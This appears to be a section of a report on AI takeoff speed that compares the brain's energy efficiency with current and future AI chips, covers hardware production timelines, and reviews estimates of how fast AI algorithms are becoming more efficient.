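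Shorter wires would save energy too. Cannell thinks the brain is 10 to 100 times wider than it strictly has to be, so he allows it a few orders of magnitude of inefficiency. But he argued that a much smaller brain would overheat. By his formula, which assumes cooling only by radiation, a brain a tenth as wide with the same power output would reach about 1,180 kelvin. One critic objected that blood cools brains, and air or liquid cools chips, by direct contact. In the critic's model, a machine half as wide would stay at the same temperature, because its shorter wires would produce less heat and the heat would have less distance to travel. Cannell answered that halving the width also cuts the surface that carries heat away to a quarter. They did not settle the question, and the critic was unsure that the model would hold in practice.

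### The 2023 prize contest

Most of the argument about wires took place in a contest. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas and was very sympathetic to them, announced it in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. It drew more than 100 technical comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes as the winners. Each got $150, and Cannell put up part of the money.

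Erdil won for pressing both sides to say exactly where they disagreed. He had proposed checking the bound against a real cable, although he doubted that a cable would violate the bound.

By the end, Gietelink Oldenziel was much more sceptical of Cannell's position. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, or at least needed a fuller explanation and peer review, and he had not realised how far Cannell's views differed from those of academic physicists. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He called himself a layman and gave the prizes for new and substantial arguments, so the awards are weak evidence about who was right. The cable calculation is better evidence because anyone can check it.

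### Where the brain's energy goes

An adult brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). In infants the share of energy is closer to half. Natural selection should therefore have favoured ways of thinking that use less energy, and a review by Jamadar (2025) describes the brain as organised to get the most computation for the least energy. But evolution could only select among designs that living cells can build and maintain, and even the most efficient of these could be far from the limits of physics.

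William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated how much of the brain's energy goes into computing. They counted the energy in ATP, the molecule that powers cells, and separated the energy neurons use to compute from the energy they use to send the results over long distances. Their first version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation in the cortex at just under 0.2 watts and communication at over 20 times as much. Their 2021 revision, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, put computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much.

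The 620,000 eV figure divides all the brain's power by its synaptic operations, so it includes the energy used for communication and for keeping cells alive. Dividing only the 0.1 watts by 1e14 operations per second gives about 6,200 eV, almost exactly Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit analog multiplication. The match is partly luck, because the 0.1 watts covers only the cortex while the operations are for the whole brain. Still, it suggests that synapses may be nearly as efficient as analog devices of their kind can be, and that most of the room for improvement is elsewhere, particularly in the wiring. If so, Cannell's case depends even more on his disputed minimum for wires.

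Levy and Calvert calculate that neural computation falls short of the ideal by a factor of 1e8. They measure the information that neurons produce per joule, and in the first version of their paper each neuron produced a little over 7 bits per second. Cannell instead counts operations at synapses, and each neuron has thousands of synapses. The gap could therefore be much smaller on his measure than on theirs.

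Other neuroscientists divide the brain's energy budget differently. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* follows earlier work in which sending signals across synapses uses the most energy, mainly to pump ions back out of the receiving cell. Whether that counts as computation or communication depends partly on definitions, and Levy and Calvert acknowledge that their division differs from earlier ones.

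Moving data is an even bigger problem for computers. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 fJ, while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 million fJ, roughly 64,000 times as much. The paper proposes reducing this traffic by having artificial neurons process more of their inputs locally, as the dendrites of real neurons do. This could save energy even without more efficient wires, because the machine would send fewer bits. Cannell's estimate takes the brain's wiring layout as given, so it leaves out this kind of saving.

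### Which limit each forecast needs

Cannell has agreed that he should say the brain is near the limits of "conventional computation". He had usually meant that, but sometimes left out the qualifier. One critic thought leaving it out made his case seem stronger than it was, because almost nobody expects the laws of thermodynamics to change, whereas engineers often get around practical limits.

He argues that the weaker claim is enough. He compares his task to showing that a particular nuclear test won't set the atmosphere on fire, which doesn't require proving that no future technology could. The takeoff he argues against would be over in days, too soon for an AI to replace its GPUs with a new kind of machine, so the relevant limit is the practical one for conventional computers.

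That defence works for a takeoff lasting days, but it makes the energy limit less important to Cannell's case. If the AI cannot get new hardware in time, it matters little whether the best possible hardware is ten or a million times better than the brain. Over several years the difference would matter a great deal, because an AI might design and build unconventional machines. Cannell cannot rule out a large gain from hardware over that period, because the brain is not close to the thermodynamic limit.

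The thermodynamic gap of about six orders of magnitude supports those who expect a fast takeoff, but exploiting it would require machines that nobody yet knows how to build at scale. Cannell estimates that wires account for about 90% of the energy, so eliminating their energy use would improve efficiency tenfold. The rest would have to come from the operations themselves, and he thinks gains that large would require fully reversible computing. For comparison, he notes that six orders of magnitude separate Intel's 286 processor from a 2022 graphics card, and that this progress took 40 years.

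Physicists disagree about whether reversible computing can avoid the Landauer cost. Wolpert thinks it cannot for a machine that people want to use more than once, because they would have to erase everything it had stored in order to reset it. Riedel disagrees because most interesting computations produce far more intermediate data than input and output, and a reversible machine could undo the intermediate steps instead of erasing them. He says the standard method makes a large computation two or three times slower at worst. Experiments support him on the basic physics. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), a review by Frank, describes one in which moving electric charge without erasing information released much less heat than kT ln 2. But moving a charge once is much simpler than running a computer, and Frank said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank,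 January 22, 2020* (2020) that the change to reversible computing may take decades even after researchers solve the fundamental problems.

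## How far computer chips can still improve

On paper, the newest conventional chips are already close to the brain in energy efficiency. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, as in Carlsmith's central estimate, it does 5e13 FLOP per joule. NVIDIA's latest AI chip, Rubin, does about a third as many at its lowest precision.

### The newest chips and the brain

Precision is how many bits a chip uses for each number it adds or multiplies. Shorter numbers take less energy to process, and neural networks tolerate the rounding errors well. NVIDIA lists a Rubin GPU at 3.5e16 operations a second with 4-bit numbers, 1.75e16 with 8-bit numbers and 4e15 with 16-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has raised the chip's power by 500 watts, to 2,300 watts.

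The table divides each rate by the power and does the same for three other chips. Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives the 750 watts for Microsoft's chip. The chip's operation rates come from heise online's *Microsoft Azure*, which also lists Google's TPU v7 at an estimated 1,000 watts.

| Precision | H100 (2022) | TPU v7 | Maia 200 | Rubin (2026) | Brain's lead over Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
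| 16-bit | 1.4e12 FLOP/J | 2.3e12 | 1.7e12 | 1.7e12 | 29 times |
| 8-bit | 2.8e12 | 4.6e12 | 6.8e12 | 7.6e12 | 7 times |
| 4-bit | none | none | 1.4e13 | 1.5e13 | 3 times |

Rubin can also do the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need, but only at 1.4e10 FLOP per joule, a thousandth of its 4-bit efficiency. A figure in FLOP per joule therefore means little unless the precision is given. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for the average synapse, so the 8-bit row is probably the fairest comparison with the brain. But the uncertainty about the brain is much larger than the differences between rows. Over Carlsmith's full range, Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic could be anywhere from 15 times more efficient than the brain to 660 times less efficient.

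### Why chips do worse in use

These are all peak rates, which real work never reaches. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a chatbot's reply at roughly 1e14 operations. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates that a typical query to a frontier model takes 0.31 watt-hours, or about 1,100 joules. These figures imply 9e10 operations per joule, about 500 times fewer than the brain and 30 times fewer than the H100's 8-bit peak. The two estimates may describe models of different sizes, so the result could easily be off by a factor of several. Still, the 500-fold gap is within the range of 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives for sustained use.

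Some of the loss happens outside the chips. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre at full load draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs alone. The rest of each server multiplies the power draw by 1.53, equipment between servers by a further 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. A brain has overheads too, since the rest of the body uses about four times as much energy as the brain.

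Fetching data from memory is a bigger problem. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that fetching a single bit from a chip's main memory uses about 5,000 femtojoules, while a whole 16-bit operation uses about 150.

Rubin also has the delay that Cannell described in the GPUs of 2023. It can do about 900 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit weight, so it has to serve hundreds of conversations at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

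When demand is low or users want fast replies, fewer conversations share each fetch from memory and more of the chip sits idle. *Energy use of AI inference* finds that public estimates based on unrealistic operating conditions overstate the energy per query by 4 to 20 times. This suggests that how a company runs its chips can affect energy per query as much as several generations of better hardware.

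Better handling of data can also raise efficiency without better arithmetic. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that NVIDIA's Rubin systems do up to 30 times more work per megawatt on coding agents than the previous generation, although Rubin's peak rate per joule is only about 1.4 times higher. NVIDIA made this measurement itself, and "up to" means it is the most favourable case. Still, better arithmetic alone could not produce a gain that large.

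Finally, AI agents repeat a lot of work. They reread earlier text at each step, whereas a person who has just read a file doesn't have to reread all of it before typing each command. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged his use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for eight weeks and reported the results in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. The agent processed 3.2 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. About 96% of them were reread text, and only 0.4% were new output. The system stores some results from the first reading, so later readings take much less computation, but they still use energy.

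### The limit for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips, the standard kind of digital chip, could ever become. Their model has two terms, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire takes up per volt. The estimates for the best possible chip doing 4-bit arithmetic are:

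- **Energy per switch:** 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules. This is 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, to make the switches reliable.
- **Number of switches:** 30 to 3,000. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in each operation, which gives the lower figure. The upper figure assumes that they all switch and that control circuits add a factor of ten.
- **Wires:** one for each switch, 12.5 to 190 nanometres long. The average on an H100 is about 240.
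- **Capacitance per metre:** between a tenth of today's value and today's value, which has hardly changed since 2007.
- **Voltage:** 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

The H100 shows why the number of switches is so uncertain. It has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is about ten times as many as a simple 16-bit multiplier needs.

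At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires use almost the same energy, about 5e-17 joules each, so together they set the limit. The energy of the wires is harder to predict because its range spans almost six orders of magnitude, compared with three and a half for the transistors. Ho and colleagues also considered leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they are off, but found it negligible in modern designs.

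They drew random values from these ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so they converted this to a 16-bit limit. The work in a simple multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16. The result, 2.9e14 operations per joule, is 207 times the H100's 1.4e12. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining gain could quite plausibly be 40 times or 1,000 times.

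A chip at this limit would be about 90 times as efficient as the brain at 4-bit precision and 24 times as efficient at 8-bit, based on Carlsmith's central estimate. That advantage of one to two orders of magnitude is not far from Cannell's conclusion about conventional computers. Ho and colleagues reached their estimate without his disputed model of wires.

Even this headroom may be hard to use. The model includes only the short wires near the arithmetic units, so it leaves out most of the energy used by memory. At the limit, a 4-bit operation would take about 0.2 femtojoules, but fetching a 4-bit number at today's 5,000 femtojoules per bit would take 100,000 times as much. Memory would have to become more efficient too, or chips would have to use each number they fetch many more times.

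Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency doubles about every two years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years, and the roughly four years between the H100 and Rubin would bring a 3.8-fold gain. Rubin is 2.7 times as efficient as the H100 at 8 bits but only 1.2 times as efficient at 16 bits. The gain is 5.4-fold if Rubin's 4-bit rate is compared with the H100's 8-bit rate.

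Much of the recent progress has therefore come from using shorter numbers. Their length can only be halved twice more, from 4 bits to 1. Shortening them also doesn't bring chips much closer to the limit, because the limit is higher for shorter numbers. By the conversion that Ho and colleagues use, Rubin is 170 times below the limit at 16 bits and 310 times below it at 4 bits, so most of the room for improvement they found in 2023 remains.

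They also point out that energy costs limit how cheap computing can get. Electricity is now about 10% of the cost of buying and running an AI chip. If chips became 100 times cheaper to buy but no more energy-efficient, the total cost would fall only about ninefold. Nearly all of the remaining cost would be electricity, so energy efficiency would matter much more than it does today.

### Forethought's larger estimates

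Forethought accepts the 200-fold figure for current technology but thinks that chips could eventually improve by about six OOMs. It starts from the Landauer limit, which allows 3e20 bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for the steps in between and rounds up to 10 erasures. The calculation is then:

- 3e20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3e19 FLOP per joule
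- 3e19 ÷ 1e13 for the best current chips = 3e6, or about 6.5 OOMs

A machine that works like today's chips would need more than ten erasures, because ordinary logic gates also discard information at intermediate steps. Ho and colleagues give a range of 30 to 3,000 switches for 4 bits, which becomes 120 to 12,000 for 8 bits if the number of switches grows with the square of the precision. Assuming one erasure per switch, the room for improvement falls to between 3.4 and 5.4 OOMs. Including their margin for reliability lowers it to between 0.9 and 4.4 OOMs. Neither range accounts for the wires.

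A reversible computer could avoid most of those erasures, but 10 would then no longer be the minimum. For example, after a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, the weights are still in memory, so a reversible machine could in principle clear its working copies without erasing any information. Forethought's figure falls somewhere between these two kinds of machine. It is a reasonable rough guide to what thermodynamics allows, which is how Forethought presents it, but it doesn't describe a chip that anyone knows how to make.

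Forethought also estimates how many more chips the world could run, using energy as the limit:

- AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and this share could rise about 100-fold.
- Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together with the larger share, this gives a factor of 300,000, which Forethought counts as about 5 OOMs.
- Capturing all the energy the sun emits would add another 9 OOMs.

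The first of these figures is already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. World electricity generation averages about 3.5 terawatts, so those chips at full power would use almost 1% of it. AI's share can now rise only 10- to 35-fold before it reaches the 10 to 30% that Forethought allows.

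Adding about 12 OOMs for software gives Forethought's totals for three kinds of intelligence explosion:

| Kind of explosion | What AI improves | Room for growth in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | software | 12 OOMs |
| AI-technology | software and chip technology | 18 OOMs |
| Full-stack | software, chip technology and chip production | 23 OOMs with energy captured on Earth, 32 with all the sun's energy |

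Astronomers know the sun's output very accurately, but the software and chip technology estimates behind these totals could each be wrong by several OOMs. If chips never get past the CMOS limit, the AI-technology total falls from 18 OOMs to 14.

### Chips that work differently

Ho and colleagues exclude several technologies from their limit, including reversible logic, analog computing, signals carried by light, and chips that compute inside their memory. Any of these might eventually beat the best CMOS chip, but the prototypes described in 2025 were far from doing so on large AI models.

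That year, the American company Lightmatter published measurements of a processor that uses light for its multiplications. It ran standard image-recognition and text-processing networks at about 6.5e13 16-bit operations a second on 80 watts, or 8e11 operations per joule, a little over half the H100's rating.

Researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to run on Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip from Intel that combines memory and arithmetic. In early tests, the model used about half as much energy as an ordinary language model on a small GPU. The largest models have thousands of times as many parameters, so they would have to be spread over many chips, and moving data between chips takes energy.

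Thermodynamic computers use random electrical noise as part of the calculation instead of suppressing it. The company Normal Computing built one with eight connected circuits, which was enough to invert small matrices. The device was a test of the principle and was very far from being able to run a language model.

Reversible logic could in theory improve efficiency the most, but Ho and colleagues note that CMOS chips would need a substantial redesign to keep the signals properly timed. Frank estimates that the change may take decades, so it would not affect a takeoff that starts soon unless AI can do most of that work much faster.

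### Energy for a whole task

FLOP per joule doesn't account for how many operations a task needs. The total energy used for a task depends on both the number of operations and the energy each one takes. The table shows how long the energy AI uses for a task could run a human brain, at 20 watts, or a whole body, at 100 watts.

The chatbot figure of 0.31 watt-hours comes from *Energy use of AI inference*. Couch (2026) estimated the figure for one coding-agent session in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* by deriving the energy per token from published estimates and applying it to logs of actual use. The last two rows come from Hausfather's logs.

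| Work done by AI | Energy | A brain could run for | A body could run for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot answer | 0.31 Wh | 56 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Couch's median session | 41 Wh | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| Hausfather's median session | 600 Wh | 30 hours | 6 hours |
| Hausfather's average day | 3,000 Wh | 150 hours | 30 hours |

If a person takes ten minutes to write what the chatbot writes, their brain uses 3.3 watt-hours, 11 times as much as the chatbot, and their whole body uses 17. The chatbot uses less energy even though its hardware does about 500 times fewer operations per joule, because it does far fewer operations. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 6e17 operations in ten minutes, 6,000 times the chatbot's 1e14. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for the chatbot, which includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model, would roughly halve its advantage.

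Agents compare less well. If Hausfather's average day of agent use replaced 16 hours of skilled work, it used about nine times as much energy as a brain uses in 16 hours, and about twice as much as a whole body. But people also need energy when they are not working. A person working eight hours a day would take two days to do the same work, and a body uses 4,800 watt-hours in two full days, more than the agents used. The 16 hours are an assumption, and nobody has measured how much human work these sessions replaced.

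The energy figures for agents are uncertain too. Hausfather had exact token counts, but Anthropic doesn't publish how much energy its models use. Three methods for converting tokens to energy gave totals of roughly 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours for the eight weeks, with a best estimate of 170. His sessions were also longer than most, involving more than a hundred calls to the model, compared with 24 in Couch's median session.

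Long texts are part of the reason agents use so much energy. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, needed about 2.5 watt-hours for a query with 10,000 tokens of input and almost 40 for one with 100,000. Operators have since found ways to reduce the energy that long inputs need. Google reports that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in one year. At the usual rate of progress, better chips would account for a factor of only 1.4 in that drop.

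A machine can already do some tasks with less energy than a brain, even though its hardware is far less efficient in use. For agents, the energy comparison depends mainly on how much work they do, so a more capable model that finishes in fewer steps would compare better without any change to the chips.

### How long new hardware takes

NVIDIA's Rubin chip took several years to make, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (2026). NVIDIA gave the chip's main specifications at a conference in March 2025 and promised it for the second half of 2026, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. The chip formally launched in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops*, 2026) and began to reach general availability in July. Even after the design was far enough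 along to announce, the chip took 16 months to reach customers. At the March 2025 conference, NVIDIA also promised the next version, Rubin Ultra, for the second half of 2027.

AI might greatly shorten the design work, but design is only one stage. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that factories can start making a new design within weeks. Making as many chips as already exist would take about a year at the growth rates they use. Introducing a new manufacturing process takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that building a gigawatt data centre takes about two years, although owners could install some new chips in existing buildings.

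Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to automate chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from one specialist to another without being written down, and testing a new process requires physical experiments. AI companies can collect data on their own programmers and run software experiments on computers they already have.

Suppose a takeoff lasts six months. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so it would grow 1.8-fold in that time without a breakthrough in chip design. If AI immediately designed a chip ten times better, and every factory was delivering it in the usual numbers after three months, computing power would instead grow sixfold. The breakthrough would therefore multiply computing power by a further 3.3, or about half an order of magnitude. This estimate is generous, because a tenfold gain is nearly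 seven years of progress at 40% a year, and the data centres would also have to be ready for the new chips.

Over several years, better chips could contribute much of the 200-fold gain that remains in conventional designs, and perhaps more if AI made unconventional designs practical. Chip production might also become much faster. Davidson and colleagues note that a population of fruit flies, each with its own brain, can double in days, so physics doesn't require years to build more computing hardware. They add that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run arbitrary programs, and that flexible hardware may take longer to make.

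## How fast AI software has been getting more efficient

A takeoff lasting weeks or months would depend mostly on better software, and the best evidence of how fast software could improve is how fast it has improved so far. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. They don't know the rate precisely, and Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collected published estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

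### Two ways to measure progress

The direct way to measure efficiency gains is to fix a level of performance and track how much computation developers need to reach it. Suppose a model from 2022 needed 1e24 FLOP of training to score 60% on a test, and a model from 2024 got the same score with 1e23. That would be a tenfold gain in two years, or about 3.2 times a year. By the same arithmetic, the 44-fold gain in the seven years after AlexNet comes to 1.7 times a year.

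The measured rate of progress depends on the test used, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out. It also depends on finding several models with nearly the same score, and small samples can give absurd answers. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve fivefold every month, or by a factor of about 244 million a year.

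The statistical method can use models with very different scores. It adds a term for time to a scaling law. A simple version is:

loss = A × C^(−a) × e^(−bt)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, excluding the part that no model could predict. C is training compute, t is time in years, and researchers choose A, a and b to fit the data. Suppose ten times more compute cuts the loss by 20%, while a year of better software cuts it by 10% with no extra compute. Tripling the compute would also cut the loss by 10%, so in this example a year of software progress has the same effect as tripling the compute.

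Newer models usually have both better software and more compute, so it is hard to tell with this method how much each contributed.

### Estimates for training

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the statistical method to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using a formula with separate terms for model size and the amount of training text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3).

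Several later analyses of takeoff used this figure, rounded to three. Updated data has since widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The formula assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that progress might be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

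Individual benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. To isolate the effect of compute, the paper compares models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since the models in each generation differed in size but shared the same algorithms and data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among the most capable models, better software added about 0.297 points a year. A year of software progress therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

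The estimates for the three generations were factors of 5, 4 and 20 per year. Including statistical error, the range was 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the highest estimate, from Llama 3.1, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got higher numbers from the direct method. It looked at the models that set records for reaching each level of capability with the least compute. A weighted average across levels was an efficiency gain of 60 times a year, but the median was 16. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, the author preferred the median because outliers such as Grok affected it less. Some levels that didn't include those outliers still gave 16 to 26 times a year. These figures measure how fast developers come to match what the best models can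 already do. That can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can copy methods and train on the leaders' output.

Anson Ho, a lead author of both Epoch papers, wrote the 2026 review. His best guess was that AI software becomes 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This includes gains from post-training, in which developers train an existing language model further, for example to reason through problems. The public data on post-training are poor, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as big, on some benchmarks, as the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind most language models.

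Ho himself found ten times a year hard to believe. Over the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, that rate would mean about a millionfold gain, yet the two models' algorithms don't look that different. He suggested that much of the gain came from better data, and that some improvements become more valuable as models get larger.

### Gains that grow with scale

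Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the sources of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains together, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a factor of 21.7. But the gains overlapped, so the modern model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

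The 2024 paper had extrapolated its trend to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. By Epoch AI's reading of their results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Extending the pattern to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they took as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave three factors:

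- 352 from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- 3.7 from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data
- 2.6 from everything else they counted

Together these factors multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two factors depend on scale, and the remaining 2.6-fold gain amounts to only 9% a year. Small developers would have gained much less. At 1e16 FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would bring in ten years.

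The large factors come from extrapolation. None of the experiments used more than about 1e18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped below 1e17, so the estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM results by at least five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small changes in the measured slopes change the estimate a lot. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. The experiments also left out post-training and did not test different datasets. But the Transformer's advantage grew even within the tested range, so at least some of the gain depends on scale.

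The measured rate of progress depends on which design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains a larger model each year using mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each word. They estimate that this design is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale. The lab's efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens as models grow, but its efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays the same. Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising rapidly for years after researchers have stopped finding anything new.

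In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed. If past progress came mainly from using a few discoveries at ever larger scale, that source of progress would run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that forecasters should stop modelling capability as algorithmic quality multiplied by compute. In its most extreme alternative model, better algorithms bring no benefit until a developer has enough compute to exploit them.

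New discoveries would still be possible on fixed hardware. AI companies already train at enormous scale, so if automated researchers found a design that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, a company could benefit as soon as it had trained a model with it. The experiments can't show how often a much larger research workforce would make such discoveries.

### How much comes from data

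Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

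At 1e19 FLOP, the largest budget tested, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combining the newest data with the newest recipe raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is well short of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

These models were tiny by current standards, and Patel and Han suspect careful data selection matters less for large ones. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, which doesn't count as efficiency in their experiment. Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that changes in network design contributed most to "speedruns", in which people compete to train a small model as fast as possible. So the share that comes from data depends heavily on the setting.

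Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same crawl of the web, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so much by filtering it. Developers can also pay experts to write new material or have AI generate it, but the experiment didn't cover this. Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers might be good at improving data, because they can try different selections and see what works.

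Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four of the existing estimates, including one for inference that got half the weight. The result was efficiency growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The table shows how long it would take at each central estimate to close the four-OOM training gap between AI and people in Forethought's toy calculation, if AI did nothing to speed up research.

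| Estimate | Gain per year | Years for a 10,000-fold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI, median for catching up | 16 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10 | 4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 | 9 |
| Tadepalli, combined estimate | 2.5 | 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | 2.1 | 12 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57 | 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without gains that depend on scale | 1.09 | over 100 |

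The higher estimates mostly include post-training and recent models, while the lower ones come from small experiments that leave out much of that. An efficiency gain of several-fold per year is therefore a reasonable estimate for all software progress at the frontier, but it is far less certain how much of that gain would continue if compute stopped growing.

### The price of an answer

AI companies rarely publish how much computation their models use to answer a question, so researchers track prices instead. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token available at the time. They then estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell, using data from April 2024 to November 2025 and including only models that no earlier model had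 beaten on both score and price.

Part of any fall in price comes from cheaper chips, and part from companies accepting thinner profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition keeps their prices close to costs. They then divided the factor by which prices fell each year by 1.43 to account for hardware costs falling 30% a year. The table gives the annual factor by which prices fell, with 90% confidence intervals.

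| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

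On GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold fall is the product of factors of about 3.2 for software, 1.43 for hardware and 1.15 for margins. On AIME, margins appear to account for a factor of 2.5.

The software figure of about three depends on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the adjusted figure fell to 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, which would mean software had got slightly worse. They argue many of those models were built for other purposes, such as speed. They also cite a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain on the same hardware from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8 times a year.

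On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given level of performance fell faster at higher scores, by 31-fold a year in the top band compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. An earlier Epoch AI study reported much larger falls, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task and the score. That study used the price per token, which doesn't account for newer models often writing many more tokens before they answer.

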